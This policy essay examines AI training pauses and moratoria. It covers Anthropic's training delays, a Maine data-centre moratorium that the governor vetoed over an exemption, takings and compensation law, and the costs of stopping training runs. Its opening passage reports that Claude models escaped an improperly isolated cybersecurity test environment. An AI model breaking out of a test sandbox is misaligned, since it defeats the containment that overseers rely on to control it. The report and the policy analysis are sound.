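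Anthropic also had escapes that summer. After reviewing more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got out of a test environment that an outside partner had failed to isolate properly. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freezing the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and pausing non-essential training. That pause exempted any training considered essential, and Anthropic's own staff decided which training qualified.

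In November Anthropic went further, delaying pretraining by six weeks. It also paused model launches and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. It was willing to postpone pretraining further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). But it continued its research and kept selling its existing models.

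| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models | ChatGPT and paid access |
| Anthropic, after the summer's escapes | "Non-essential" training | Training it considered essential |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model, and launches | Research and existing products |

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend the time on post-training, as it might have done anyway. The chart Anthropic published four days later shows a new internal model in November with a much lower loss, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Still, a pause that stops only the start of new pretraining disrupts a developer least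 just after it has finished a run.

### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

Lifland explains that the AI Futures Project's estimate of a two-to-three-day delay assumes that pretraining starts six weeks late while research and development continue. The estimate is a median, so the delay is longer in half of the simulated futures and shorter in the other half.

The 42-day delay shrinks to two or three days because a later run can use better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of research makes the delayed run about 13 per cent more efficient than it would have been in November. The model arrives late but is somewhat better, and researchers keep working with the existing models while they wait. This explanation is simpler than the Project's own calculation, which also has to allow for AI speeding up the research.

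Anthropic's 14-day wait might achieve more than its six-week delay to a single pretraining run, because the wait applies to each new model before it can help build the next. Lifland's group expects that if the company kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI is accelerating AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

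Amodei wants a law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. The Project's estimate for such a rule is about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. But these figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than its predecessors. A developer that released ten small updates, none significantly more capable than the one before, might never have to wait.

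## Does refusing exemptions make a moratorium impossible to pass?

Refusing a single exemption can be enough to stop a moratorium from becoming law. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to block permits for large data centres until November 2027, which would have been the first statewide moratorium of its kind in the United States. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill and wrote that she would have signed it if lawmakers had exempted one project, at a closed paper mill in Jay. But an exemption would have won over few opponents besides the governor, since most of the lawmakers who opposed the moratorium had also voted against an exemption.

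### The bill and the mill

The Maine bill, L.D. 307, would have barred towns and state agencies until 1 November 2027 from accepting or approving applications for any data centre with a load of 20 megawatts or more. Lawmakers adopted the wording in *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which covers permits for "development, construction or operation". The bill would also have created a council to study how data centres affect electricity bills, the grid and the environment, and to report by February 2027.

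L.D. 307 had no exemptions, but it restricted only officials, so a developer who already held every permit could have carried on building. Sanders' S. 4214, by contrast, would stop work even at half-built sites. The Jay developer, Tony McDonald, said he had the permits he needed to start building but not the ones he would need at the end, so under L.D. 307 he might have finished a data centre that he couldn't legally open.

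A project at the former Loring Air Force Base was slightly over the 20-megawatt limit. The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* describes an agreement for 24 megawatts, on top of 2 already available in the building. The developer could presumably have avoided needing an exemption by opening a centre just under the limit. McDonald did not have that option because he planned to use 82 megawatts.

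Jay had lost its mill in 2023. In her veto letter (Maine governor's office, 2026), Mills wrote that the $550 million project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She added that it was under contract, had received several permits and followed two years of work by the town. Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored the moratorium, disputed much of this, saying that some of the permits were for an earlier project and that officials had not issued others (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). She also said that town officials had heard about the data centre only after she introduced her bill.

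Both accounts could be partly true if Jay had spent two years trying to redevelop the mill and the data centre became part of that effort late. The governor and the sponsor disagreed about how far along the project was, even though it was a single building in a small town.

### What the exemption would have allowed

The committee handling the bill also produced a rival version with an exemption process, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*. A developer applying to the Public Utilities Commission, the state's electricity regulator, would have had to show that, before the law took effect, it controlled the site and had secured grid capacity there. It also would have had to be able to finance the project, pay for any grid upgrades, and avoid materially raising other customers' bills or harming local water supplies.

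The exemption was case-by-case and had a cut-off date. An exempt data centre could not have used more electricity than it had stated in its application unless the commission held a hearing and approved the increase, and then only up to 100 megawatts from the grid. The exemption would have ended with the moratorium in November 2027.

Its weak point was the cut-off. Ordinary Maine laws take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, so developers would have had about three months to buy an option on a site and get a letter from the utility confirming capacity. Either would have cost much less than building. The commission could still have refused a developer without funding or customers for its plans.

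Reviewing applications would have cost the commission an estimated $201,608 in consultants' fees, more than twice the $95,000 set aside for the study council. A later exemption amendment, sponsored by Sachs, would have recovered some of the cost through filing fees, according to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"*.

The larger loss would have been the data centres themselves. *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (Budion, 2026) reports that lawmakers intended the exemption process for the Jay project and a second one in Sanford. The Jay project would have taken over the mill's 82-megawatt electricity agreement. McDonald said the grid could supply up to 200 megawatts there without improvements and that the centre would use far less water than the mill had. Sachs and her colleagues asked for proof of the project's claims about water and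 energy but did not get it.

An 82-megawatt project is large enough to matter for an AI pause. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 82 megawatts could power almost 60,000 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, they could perform 10^25 operations in about five days. McDonald said his project was nothing like the enormous centres that power AI, but neither version of the bill would have limited what the owner did with the chips.

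### Who voted against the exemption

On 6 April the Maine House rejected an exemption by 115 votes to 29 and then approved the moratorium without one by 82 to 62. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 735* (2026) and *Roll Call No. 736* (2026) show how each member voted on the two questions.

| | For the exemption | Against the exemption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the moratorium | 19 | 63 | 82 |
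| Against the moratorium | 10 | 52 | 62 |
| Total | 29 | 115 | 144 |

Many supporters of the moratorium had principled reasons to refuse exemptions. Representative Ambureen Rana later argued that exempting particular places wouldn't work because the effects of a data centre could reach beyond town lines. Sachs also voted no, despite having sponsored an exemption amendment.

The 52 members who opposed both the exemption and the moratorium are more surprising. If they had all voted for the exemption, it would have passed 81 to 63. They included Representative Steven Foster, who three weeks later applauded Mills for trying to let the Jay project go ahead. Foster and his colleagues may have disliked the exemption process itself. But anyone who wanted no moratorium also had a tactical reason to vote against the exemption, because without it the governor was more likely to veto the moratorium.

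Opponents' public objections fit this pattern. Several come from the debates described in *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (Budion, 2026). WBUR (2026) quotes Dan Diorio, who spoke for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would exempting Jay have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jay would lose jobs and tax revenue | Mills and local officials | Yes |
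| Companies would build in states that burn more coal | Sen. Matt Harrington | No |
| Existing environmental rules are enough | Rep. Steven Foster | No |
| America's enemies will keep building | Rep. Billy Bob Faulkingham | No |
| Any industry that loses political favour could face a ban | Dan Diorio | No |

Exempting Jay might even have strengthened Diorio's objection by showing that a developer with the governor's support could escape the ban. A House majority for both a moratorium and an exemption would have been narrow at best, and it would have needed many members who had just voted against the exemption.

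### Was Jay the real reason for the veto?

Mills had asked for the exemption before the final votes. "There needs to be a carveout for Jay," she said at a budget ceremony, according to the Bangor Daily News, though she did not directly say whether she would sign the bill without one. The House gave the bill final approval on 14 April, 79 to 62, and the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026) records a vote of 21 to 13 the same day. Mills vetoed the bill ten days later. In her veto letter, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and gave the missing exemption as her only reason for refusing to sign.

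Seth Berry, who runs the campaign group Our Power, called the concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse". Mills was also running for the U.S. Senate at the time and may have had other reasons she did not give. However, two of her other actions suggest that she wasn't simply trying to please the industry. She set up a similar study council by executive order on 29 April, and the day before the veto she signed a separate bill that denied data centres some tax breaks.

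The letters of support Mills cited are weaker evidence than they first appear. She wrote that the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had asked her to exempt the project. O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, later reported emails showing that a developer had solicited local letters to give her "cover" for the veto. Solicited letters can still be sincere, and Berry's group had helped organise nearly 6,880 letters on the other side. But county leaders wrote after Mills had publicly called for the exemption, so their letters probably helped her defend a position she already held.

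Supporters of the moratorium needed two-thirds of those voting to override the veto. They got 72 of 137 votes in the House on 29 April, 20 too few, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). Seven members who had backed the bill on 6 April voted against the override, and six of them had wanted the exemption. Keeping all seven would have brought the total to 79, still 13 short, so refusing the exemption lost the override some votes but did not decide the result.

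### Would an exemption have saved the bill?

With the exemption, the moratorium probably would have become law, because the bill would then have needed only ordinary majorities and the governor's signature. On 6 April the House needed 73 votes and had 82, so the bill could have lost nine supporters and still passed. Some of the 63 members who had opposed the exemption might have abandoned the bill over it, but most would probably have preferred a moratorium with the exemption to no moratorium. Some of the ten opponents of the bill who had voted for the exemption might have switched to supporting the bill. In the Senate, the bill could have lost three of its 21 supporters and still passed.

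Representative Tracy Quint, a Republican, voted for the moratorium, the exemption and the override. Quint said both parties had failed the state by refusing the exemption, Kail reports in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*. By number of projects, Quint had a point, because supporters gave up a pause on every other large project in Maine to avoid exempting one or two.

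They would have looked wiser if Mills had been bluffing. In the earlier illustration, an exemption that removed a third of the delay was worth accepting if it made the bill at least one and a half times as likely to pass. By mid-April, the strict Maine bill had little chance of surviving a veto, so an exemption that gave it almost any realistic chance of being signed would have met that test. Accepting an exemption might still have invited more requests, a risk that can't be estimated from one vote.

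### What happened at Jay

The veto of Maine's moratorium was meant to protect the project, but the project stalled anyway. In June, seven weeks after the veto, *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says* (LaFlamme, 2026) reported that Sentinel Data Centers did not intend to go ahead with it. McDonald had expected to begin demolition in July.

In November the site's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, revived its data centre plan and applied for new permits (Valigra 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). It wanted to install computing equipment, a sewer and backup power (McGuire 2026, *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center*). L.D. 307 would have stopped officials from accepting those applications for another year. The next day Hannah Pingree, the governor-elect, said Jay should not be a data centre "testing ground" (Valigra 2026, *Hannah Pingree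 says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). The company then scheduled an open house for 10 December to answer residents' questions (The Maine Monitor, *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*).

During the override debate, Representative Daniel Ankeles said the project might survive an 18-month pause in some form. McDonald said a pause would kill it. The project's return after five months on hold somewhat supports Ankeles's view, although an 18-month legal ban would have been a much harder test for investors.

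The delay also shows that officials can learn little from an applicant's confidence. Mills had described the project as under contract, and an exemption granted on that basis in May would have covered a plan that lost its data centre company in June. If the exemption had been attached to the site, the owner could have kept it and looked for another company, but if it had covered only the project described in the application, JGT2 would have had to apply again.

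Maine still got part of what the moratorium was meant to provide. In early December a state panel recommended rules that would remove several incentives developers often seek (Shepherd 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). But developers could apply for permits while the panel worked.

### Moratoria in other places

Bangor, Maine's third-largest city, passed its own six-month ban in the same week that the legislature finished work on L.D. 307, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maine lawmakers pass first-in-nation temporary statewide ban on data centers*. The city's ban didn't need Mills's signature. Other towns and cities have passed similar bans. A city can do this more easily than a state because far fewer projects are affected, and a developer who can't build there can try the next town. For the same reasons, a local ban is weak evidence of whether a country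 could stop its leading AI projects.

By late April lawmakers had proposed statewide moratoria in at least a dozen states, but only Maine's had passed even one chamber, according to Newsday. The opponents included data centre developers, technology companies, chambers of commerce, electric utilities and labour unions.

At least one of the stalled bills did protect existing projects. Georgia's House Bill 1012 would have stopped cities and counties from issuing data centre permits until March 2027, but it exempted approvals issued before 1 July 2026, according to CoStar. That date was still in the future, so developers could have avoided the moratorium by getting approval quickly. Even with this exemption, the bill had not passed either chamber. Maine's bill passed both chambers without one, and the omission became an obstacle only when the bill reached the governor. The two states differ in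 many other ways, but a grandfathering clause was clearly not enough to get Georgia's bill through the legislature.

Milder bills can also fail at that stage. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed data centre regulations in 2026, and one of his deputies later urged Congress to pass them (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*). This may be because officials fear losing business if their state acts alone. An exemption would do little to ease that fear, but a national rule would remove most of it.

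### The bills in Congress

Neither S. 4214 nor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had become law by early December 2026. S. 4214 had little chance of advancing in either chamber when Sanders introduced it, and Fortune judged the superintelligence bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Builders, suppliers and unions with work at half-built data centres have an immediate reason to oppose S. 4214. Letting them finish current sites would reduce that opposition. But it would not satisfy a construction union that expected its members to work on the next site too, or a technology company that needed more computing power every year.

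Critics of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have raised both kinds of objection. Schlangen complained in Reason that it would outlaw models people already use. That complaint is partly about existing projects, and sponsors could answer it by exempting those models. Amodei objects to stopping AI development at all, because authoritarian states might get ahead. Faulkingham made much the same argument about data centres in Maine, and he voted against exempting Jay. In the Maine House, 52 of the 62 opponents of the moratorium also rejected the exemption. If members of Congress behaved the same way, sponsors who offered an exemption would win over few opponents.

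Sponsors of a federal bill might gain more from people nominally on their own side. Mills supported a moratorium in principle, and the six House members who abandoned the bill after voting for the exemption had supported it in practice. Sponsors would have to find out which wavering colleagues objected to the lack of a particular exemption and which were using that objection as a polite way to say no.

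### Public support for a pause

Sachs said Mills was resisting the will of most people in Maine by vetoing the bill, and Berry said his group had never seen an issue with such strong support from both parties. Nearly 6,880 letters is a lot for a state bill, but Maine has about 1.4 million people, and residents who write to politicians are not a random sample.

A poll would be better evidence, but its result could depend heavily on the wording of the question. Mills would have supported a temporary halt to approvals of large data centres in Maine, but not if Jay lost its project. Many voters might likewise support an AI pause in general but object if it delayed a medical product or closed a building site near their home. Asking only about a pause in general would overstate support for a moratorium without exemptions, while mentioning the jobs at stake but not the risks that led lawmakers to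 propose a pause would understate it.

### How far the Maine case reaches

One veto doesn't prove that every moratorium needs exemptions. Mills had lived for years in the county that includes Jay and wrote about the mill's importance to generations of families there. A governor from another part of Maine might have signed. The state also had few large data centre projects, so each one stood out more than it would have in Virginia or Texas.

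The case is better evidence about data centres than about training runs. A town with a half-built data centre expects jobs and taxes from it, so the developer can ask local officials to write letters. A training run may be worth far more money, but few of the people who would be hurt by stopping it live near the chips. Its owner would have to rely on lobbyists, investors and customers, or on the argument about foreign rivals. The owner could also threaten to move the work, which would be easier than moving a building.

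A federal moratorium could face more requests for exemptions than Maine's did, because more people could block it. In Maine, Governor Mills cared strongly about one project, and the legislature was well short of the votes to override her veto. A federal moratorium would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Any of the senators needed to reach 60 could ask for an exemption for a project in their own state, as Mills did. If ten of them each asked to exempt one data centre the size of Jay's, those projects would total 820 megawatts, enough by the earlier estimate for almost 600,000 chips.

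## Can compensation replace exemptions?

Instead of exempting an existing project, a government can stop it and pay the owner. The US Constitution would probably require little or no payment for a short halt, but it is less clear what it would require for a long one. Germany paid billions of euros to owners of power plants it closed early, while a Dutch court awarded nothing to the owners of coal plants that were only a few years old. By one published estimate, stopping a half-finished training run would cost a government roughly $300 million. Stopping a half-built data centre could cost several billion.

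### Does stopping a project change the past?

A company's lawyers might first argue that the moratorium is retroactive, because the project was legal when it began. American courts presume that a statute does not apply retroactively unless Congress clearly intended it to. In the leading case, *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Barbara Landgraf had sued over sexual harassment at work, and Congress allowed damages in such cases while her appeal was pending. The US Supreme Court held that she could not claim them. It said a law is retroactive if it removes rights people had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct or adds duties to completed transactions.

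A law that stops a training run is not retroactive, provided it penalises only computing done after it takes effect. The Court noted that a new gambling ban harms somebody who has begun to build a casino, but is still a law about the future. The owner of a half-built data centre is in the same position. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt with clear wording, such as S. 4214's ban on letting construction "commence or proceed".

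A threshold that counts earlier computing is a harder case. Suppose a run has used 4 × 10^25 operations when Congress bans any run whose total exceeds 10^25. The developer's next operation would be illegal only because of computing that was legal at the time. Courts generally let laws depend on earlier facts, so they would probably uphold the ban. But prosecutors could not charge anyone for the earlier operations, because the Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal when people did them.

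### When a halt becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Seizing a company's chips would plainly be a taking. A rule that leaves the chips with the company but restricts their use is a taking only if it goes too far.

Courts usually decide whether a regulation is a taking that requires compensation with the test from the US Supreme Court's *Penn Cent. Transp. Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The city had declared Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to allow a 50-storey office building above it. The Court weighed the owner's financial loss, its investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return.

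The Court gave these factors no fixed weights, so the result for a training run is hard to predict. The developer's loss is limited if it keeps its saved copy, its chips and its existing products. It expected to finish the run, but it had years of warning that governments might intervene. A general rule against a dangerous activity looks more like ordinary safety regulation than like the government taking property for its own use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, a 1992 case about beachfront land, the Court said that owners of personal property should expect that new rules might make it worthless. That remark weakens the developer's claim because chips and model parameters are not land.

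*Lucas* helps the owner of a data centre more, because it makes a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land automatically a taking, unless older principles such as nuisance law already prohibited the use. The owner could argue that a moratorium removes all such use of a half-built site while the moratorium lasts.

The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) describes how landowners around Lake Tahoe sought compensation for a 32-month building moratorium and lost. The Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, because the land keeps its value for the years afterwards. Judges must apply the *Penn Central* test instead. The majority said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. In *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (2002) agreed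 that owners must put up with ordinary planning delays, but he counted the Tahoe restrictions as lasting almost six years and thought the landowners deserved payment.

The owner of a data centre stopped for one year would probably lose a takings claim, especially if the owner could sell the site or use it for something else. Under S. 4214, which has no end date, the claim would get stronger every year. A developer would also have a better claim if the government ordered it to delete its saved copy of the model. Courts have not decided any of these questions because no AI moratorium exists. Even a developer that won a takings claim would normally get money rather than permission to continue, so its training run would stay stopped during the lawsuit.

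### Building permits and vested rights

State law gives some builders a stronger claim. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a builder who has made enough progress under the old rules may finish the project despite new ones. According to the law firm Vorys, rights may vest in some states when the builder files a complete permit application or receives a permit. Other states require both official approval and substantial spending or work in good faith.

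The owner of a half-built data centre with all its permits would often have vested rights under state law. A training run needs no such permit, so its developer has no comparable claim. Vested rights mainly restrict towns and counties, and they could not block a valid federal moratorium because federal law overrides state law.

In North Carolina, ECO TIP West sued Chatham County over a 12-month moratorium that blocked a planned 750-megawatt data centre, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The company says it spent more than $11 million after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the site allowed a data centre.

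The $11 million the company has spent is small for such a large project. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 750 megawatts would cost about $28.5 billion, and the company has spent less than 0.05 per cent of that. Compensation would mean refunding that spending, whereas a win on vested rights would let the company build the whole project.

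A rural county may not have $11 million to spare, and the threat of a large claim can be enough to end a moratorium. Hill County in Texas adopted a moratorium of up to a year in May 2026. A developer sued for $100 million, and the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium two weeks after adopting it (Goldenstein 2026, *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit*). WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the developer eventually dropped the case for $100,000 in legal fees.

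The Hill County case is little guide to how a court would judge the takings claim, because Texas counties generally lack zoning powers and this one may have had no authority to impose a moratorium. In Minnesota, the owner of a data centre is also challenging the city of Eagan's authority to impose a one-year ban, and wants $50,000 in damages, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Congress has much clearer power to regulate a national industry, and much more money to pay compensation.

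### What Germany paid for

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how a government can create a claim against itself. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still generate. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government let the reactors run longer. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed that decision and set closing dates for all of them. Some owners could no longer generate all the electricity they had been promised.

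In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but required the government to compensate companies for two kinds of loss. Vattenfall and RWE had been promised volumes of electricity that they could not generate in their own plants, and some companies had invested in their reactors because of the 2010 extension. The government amended the law in 2018 and agreed to pay up to €1 billion, but in 2020 the court found the changes inadequate, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

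The government settled in 2021 for about €2.428 billion. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON's PreussenElektra. About €2.3 billion of this was for unused electricity, which works out to about 69 million megawatt-hours at the agreed rate of €33.22 per megawatt-hour.

In return, the companies withdrew all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration claim, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government said the settlement was well below the companies' original demands, and Vattenfall called it "conservative" in a statement carried by IndustryEMEA's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*. But part of the compensation resulted from the government's own change of mind, since the companies would not have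 made the wasted investments if it had never extended the reactors' lives.

An AI law could create a similar claim by giving an exempt training run a fixed allowance of computation. If officials promised a developer 6 × 10^25 more operations and later withdrew the promise, the developer could show exactly how much it had lost. American courts might not treat such an allowance as property, especially if the law said officials could revoke it. Without such a clause, an exemption meant to avoid compensation could make compensation more likely.

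In 2020, Germany agreed to pay €4.35 billion to two owners of plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. In return, the companies agreed to close their plants by 2038 at the latest and gave up their right to sue. Critics objected that rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway, so taxpayers were compensating the owners for profits they would never have made. The European Commission opened an inquiry into the payments in 2021 and approved RWE's share in 2023.

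Germany handled hard coal plants differently, by asking their owners to bid the payment they would accept to close. Winning bidders in the first auction received an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, far below the maximum of €165,000. The winners included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which was only five years old. An auction can reveal that an owner would accept much less than its lobbyists demand, but it needs many bidders, and three or four AI developers could easily guess one another's bids.

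None of this money went to the towns that would lose jobs, so Germany separately promised its coal regions up to €40 billion. In Maine, Governor Mills's objection was mainly about jobs, so paying the Jay developer would not have met it, but paying the town might have.

### What the Netherlands refused to pay

In 2019 the Dutch parliament banned coal-fired electricity generation from 2030. RWE and Uniper had opened new coal plants in 2015 and 2016 and expected to run them for about 40 years. RWE claimed €1.4 billion in damages and Uniper €1 billion, according to DutchNews.nl's *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022).

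The District Court of The Hague rejected both claims in November 2022. It accepted that the law interfered with the companies' property but found the interference lawful and proportionate, as IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper* explains. The judges thought that the owners should have seen a ban coming, given how much carbon dioxide coal plants emit, and that they had had time to adjust. The government had argued that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted the state to pay for bad investments, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

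Refusing to pay did not end the dispute, because both companies had also filed international arbitration claims, for €2.4 billion in total. A German court ruled those claims inadmissible, but according to SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of the companies, the ruling did not directly stop the arbitration. Germany had spent €2.428 billion partly to end such cases.

An AI developer would get much less notice than RWE and Uniper, which had more than ten years. The Dutch government did pay Vattenfall €52.5 million for its Hemweg coal plant, which had to close within months. A sudden halt is therefore harder to defend without payment, at least under European property law. But giving AI developers years to adjust would defeat the purpose of a moratorium, so governments may have to compensate them instead.

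### The price of a stopped training run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The figure is still a reasonable guide to the cost of an expensive run, because Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026 and the highest is in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

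Suppose a moratorium stops a run of this size halfway. The developer has used $245 million of computing and has 123 million chip-hours left, which it can use to serve customers or rent out. If it earns $1.50 an hour from them instead of the $2 they are worth, it loses another $62 million. The table adds two larger claims that the developer's lawyers might make.

| Claim | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
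| Computing already used | Half of $490 million | $245 million |
| Lower earnings from the freed chips | 123 million hours × $0.50 | $62 million |
| Research behind the model | $490 million ÷ 0.096, minus the run itself | $4.6 billion |
| Four months of lost gross profit | GPT-5's gross profit in 2025 | $2 billion |

The research figure is based on *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which estimates that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. A government shouldn't pay for the other 90 per cent, because the company still has what it learned and can use it in later models. The government also has good reason to refuse claims for lost profits, which depend on the developer's own forecast of how well an unfinished model would sell.

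That leaves about $307 million, which is still generous for a temporary pause because the developer would receive the money and keep a half-trained model that it could finish later. The government could ask for the $245 million back if training resumed.

The rental price of the freed chips is uncertain. It may hold up, which would help the government, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, leaving many other possible users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also found in May 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than supply. But a pause that also stopped research would release far more chips at once. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers. Rental prices could fall sharply if every developer tried to rent out its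 research chips in the same week.

Larger runs will also cost more. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic postponed to January 2027 will need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, achieves a quarter of that, and costs $2 an hour, the run would cost about $3.4 billion. Stopping it halfway would waste at most $1.7 billion of computing. These figures are probably too high, because newer chips should do the same work for less money.

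### A half-built data centre is more expensive

Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If they make up a similar share of the $38 billion up-front cost, the building, power and cooling cost about $15 billion. An owner halfway through that work has spent about $7.6 billion and can sell only an unfinished building.

For a one-year pause, the government could pay only for the delay. At 8 per cent interest, the delay would cost about $600 million, plus the expense of protecting the site from the weather. For a permanent ban, the bill could approach the full $7.6 billion, minus whatever another buyer would pay.

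The servers would normally keep much of their value because the owner could install them elsewhere. S. 4214's limits on upgrades and exports would make that difficult. Roughly $23 billion of servers per gigawatt could then be stranded, including equipment ordered but not yet received.

Contracts for future computing could lead to much larger claims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a moratorium left the company with no use for even a tenth of that computing, it could ask for $80 billion. A compensation law would invite such claims unless it specified which losses it covered.

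### Would companies start projects in order to be paid?

Kaplow's objection to exemptions applies to compensation too. Suppose a run costs $490 million and will bring in $580 million if the developer finishes it. The developer sees a 30 per cent chance that a ban will stop the run after half the money is spent. Without compensation, its expected return is 0.7 × $90 million minus 0.3 × $245 million, a loss of $10.5 million, so it doesn't start. If the government promises to refund what it spends on computing, it expects a gain of $63 million and goes ahead.

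A developer might even welcome a ban if its training run was going badly, because compensation would return the money it had spent on a model nobody would have bought. The Dutch government accused the coal companies of trying to do something similar.

Lawmakers could remove most of this incentive by refunding only the cost of computing done before they announced the bill. Germany's court used a similar cutoff when it protected investments that companies made after the 2010 extension but before the government changed course in March 2011.

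Refunds also remove the reason to rush to qualify. In the earlier example, an afternoon of training that cost $1 million could win an exemption worth $400 million, but the refund would be only $1 million. A company could still inflate its costs, for instance by renting chips from a related company at a high price, so the government would have to pay a standard market rate for chip-hours it could verify.

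### Paying compared with exempting

In the earlier illustration, a twelve-month pause produced six months of delay, but only four if existing runs could continue for four months. Suppose the government instead stopped three half-finished runs the size of Grok 4's and paid $307 million for each. It would spend about $920 million to keep the other two months of delay, or $460 million a month. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the payment is worthwhile as long as those two months lower the chance of one by more than about one in 11,000. The real cost to society is smaller than the payment, because most of it only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders.

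Paying compensation instead of granting exemptions looks like a good bargain for training runs to anyone who takes the danger seriously. It is less clearly a good bargain for data centres, because compensation for a few gigawatts of unfinished buildings could cost more than Germany's entire nuclear settlement.

The leading developers would probably still prefer an exemption. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a refund of $245 million would be less than 0.2 per cent of that. It would care far more about releasing its next model before its rivals. A refund would matter more to a small, indebted developer, but such a company has much less influence in Congress.

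## How to draft a moratorium with narrow, expiring exemptions

A moratorium will probably end up with exemptions even if its sponsors write none. Suppose the law forbids all further training of frontier models, and a company finds that a model already on sale helps people make nerve gas. An official would probably decide that the post-training needed to fix the model doesn't count as training. The moratorium would then have an exemption with no size limit, no end date and perhaps no public record.

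Supporters of narrow exemptions think lawmakers should specify in advance how many there will be, how large they can be and when they end. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees a similar need for detail in proposals to slow AI down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he argues that if nobody works out mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later. He opposes a full pause, calling it a blunder because AI development might resume in a worse position.

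### Seven clauses

A moratorium on training runs above 10^25 operations could contain the clauses below. The figures are illustrative, and similar clauses for data centres would use megawatts instead of operations.

1. Cut-off date. No project qualifies if it began after the day the sponsors announced the bill.
2. Closed list. An independent panel proposes a list of exempt projects, each of which must meet a need outside the company that no existing model can meet. Congress accepts or rejects the whole list, and no official may add to it.
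3. Shrinking allowance. All listed projects together may use 2 × 10^25 operations in the first three months. In each later quarter they may use half as much as in the quarter before.
4. Shared allowance. The panel divides each quarter's allowance among the projects and may not borrow from a later quarter.
5. Expiry date. Every exemption ends after six months unless Congress passes a law renewing it. A renewal may replace one project with another but may not raise the allowance. The moratorium continues either way.
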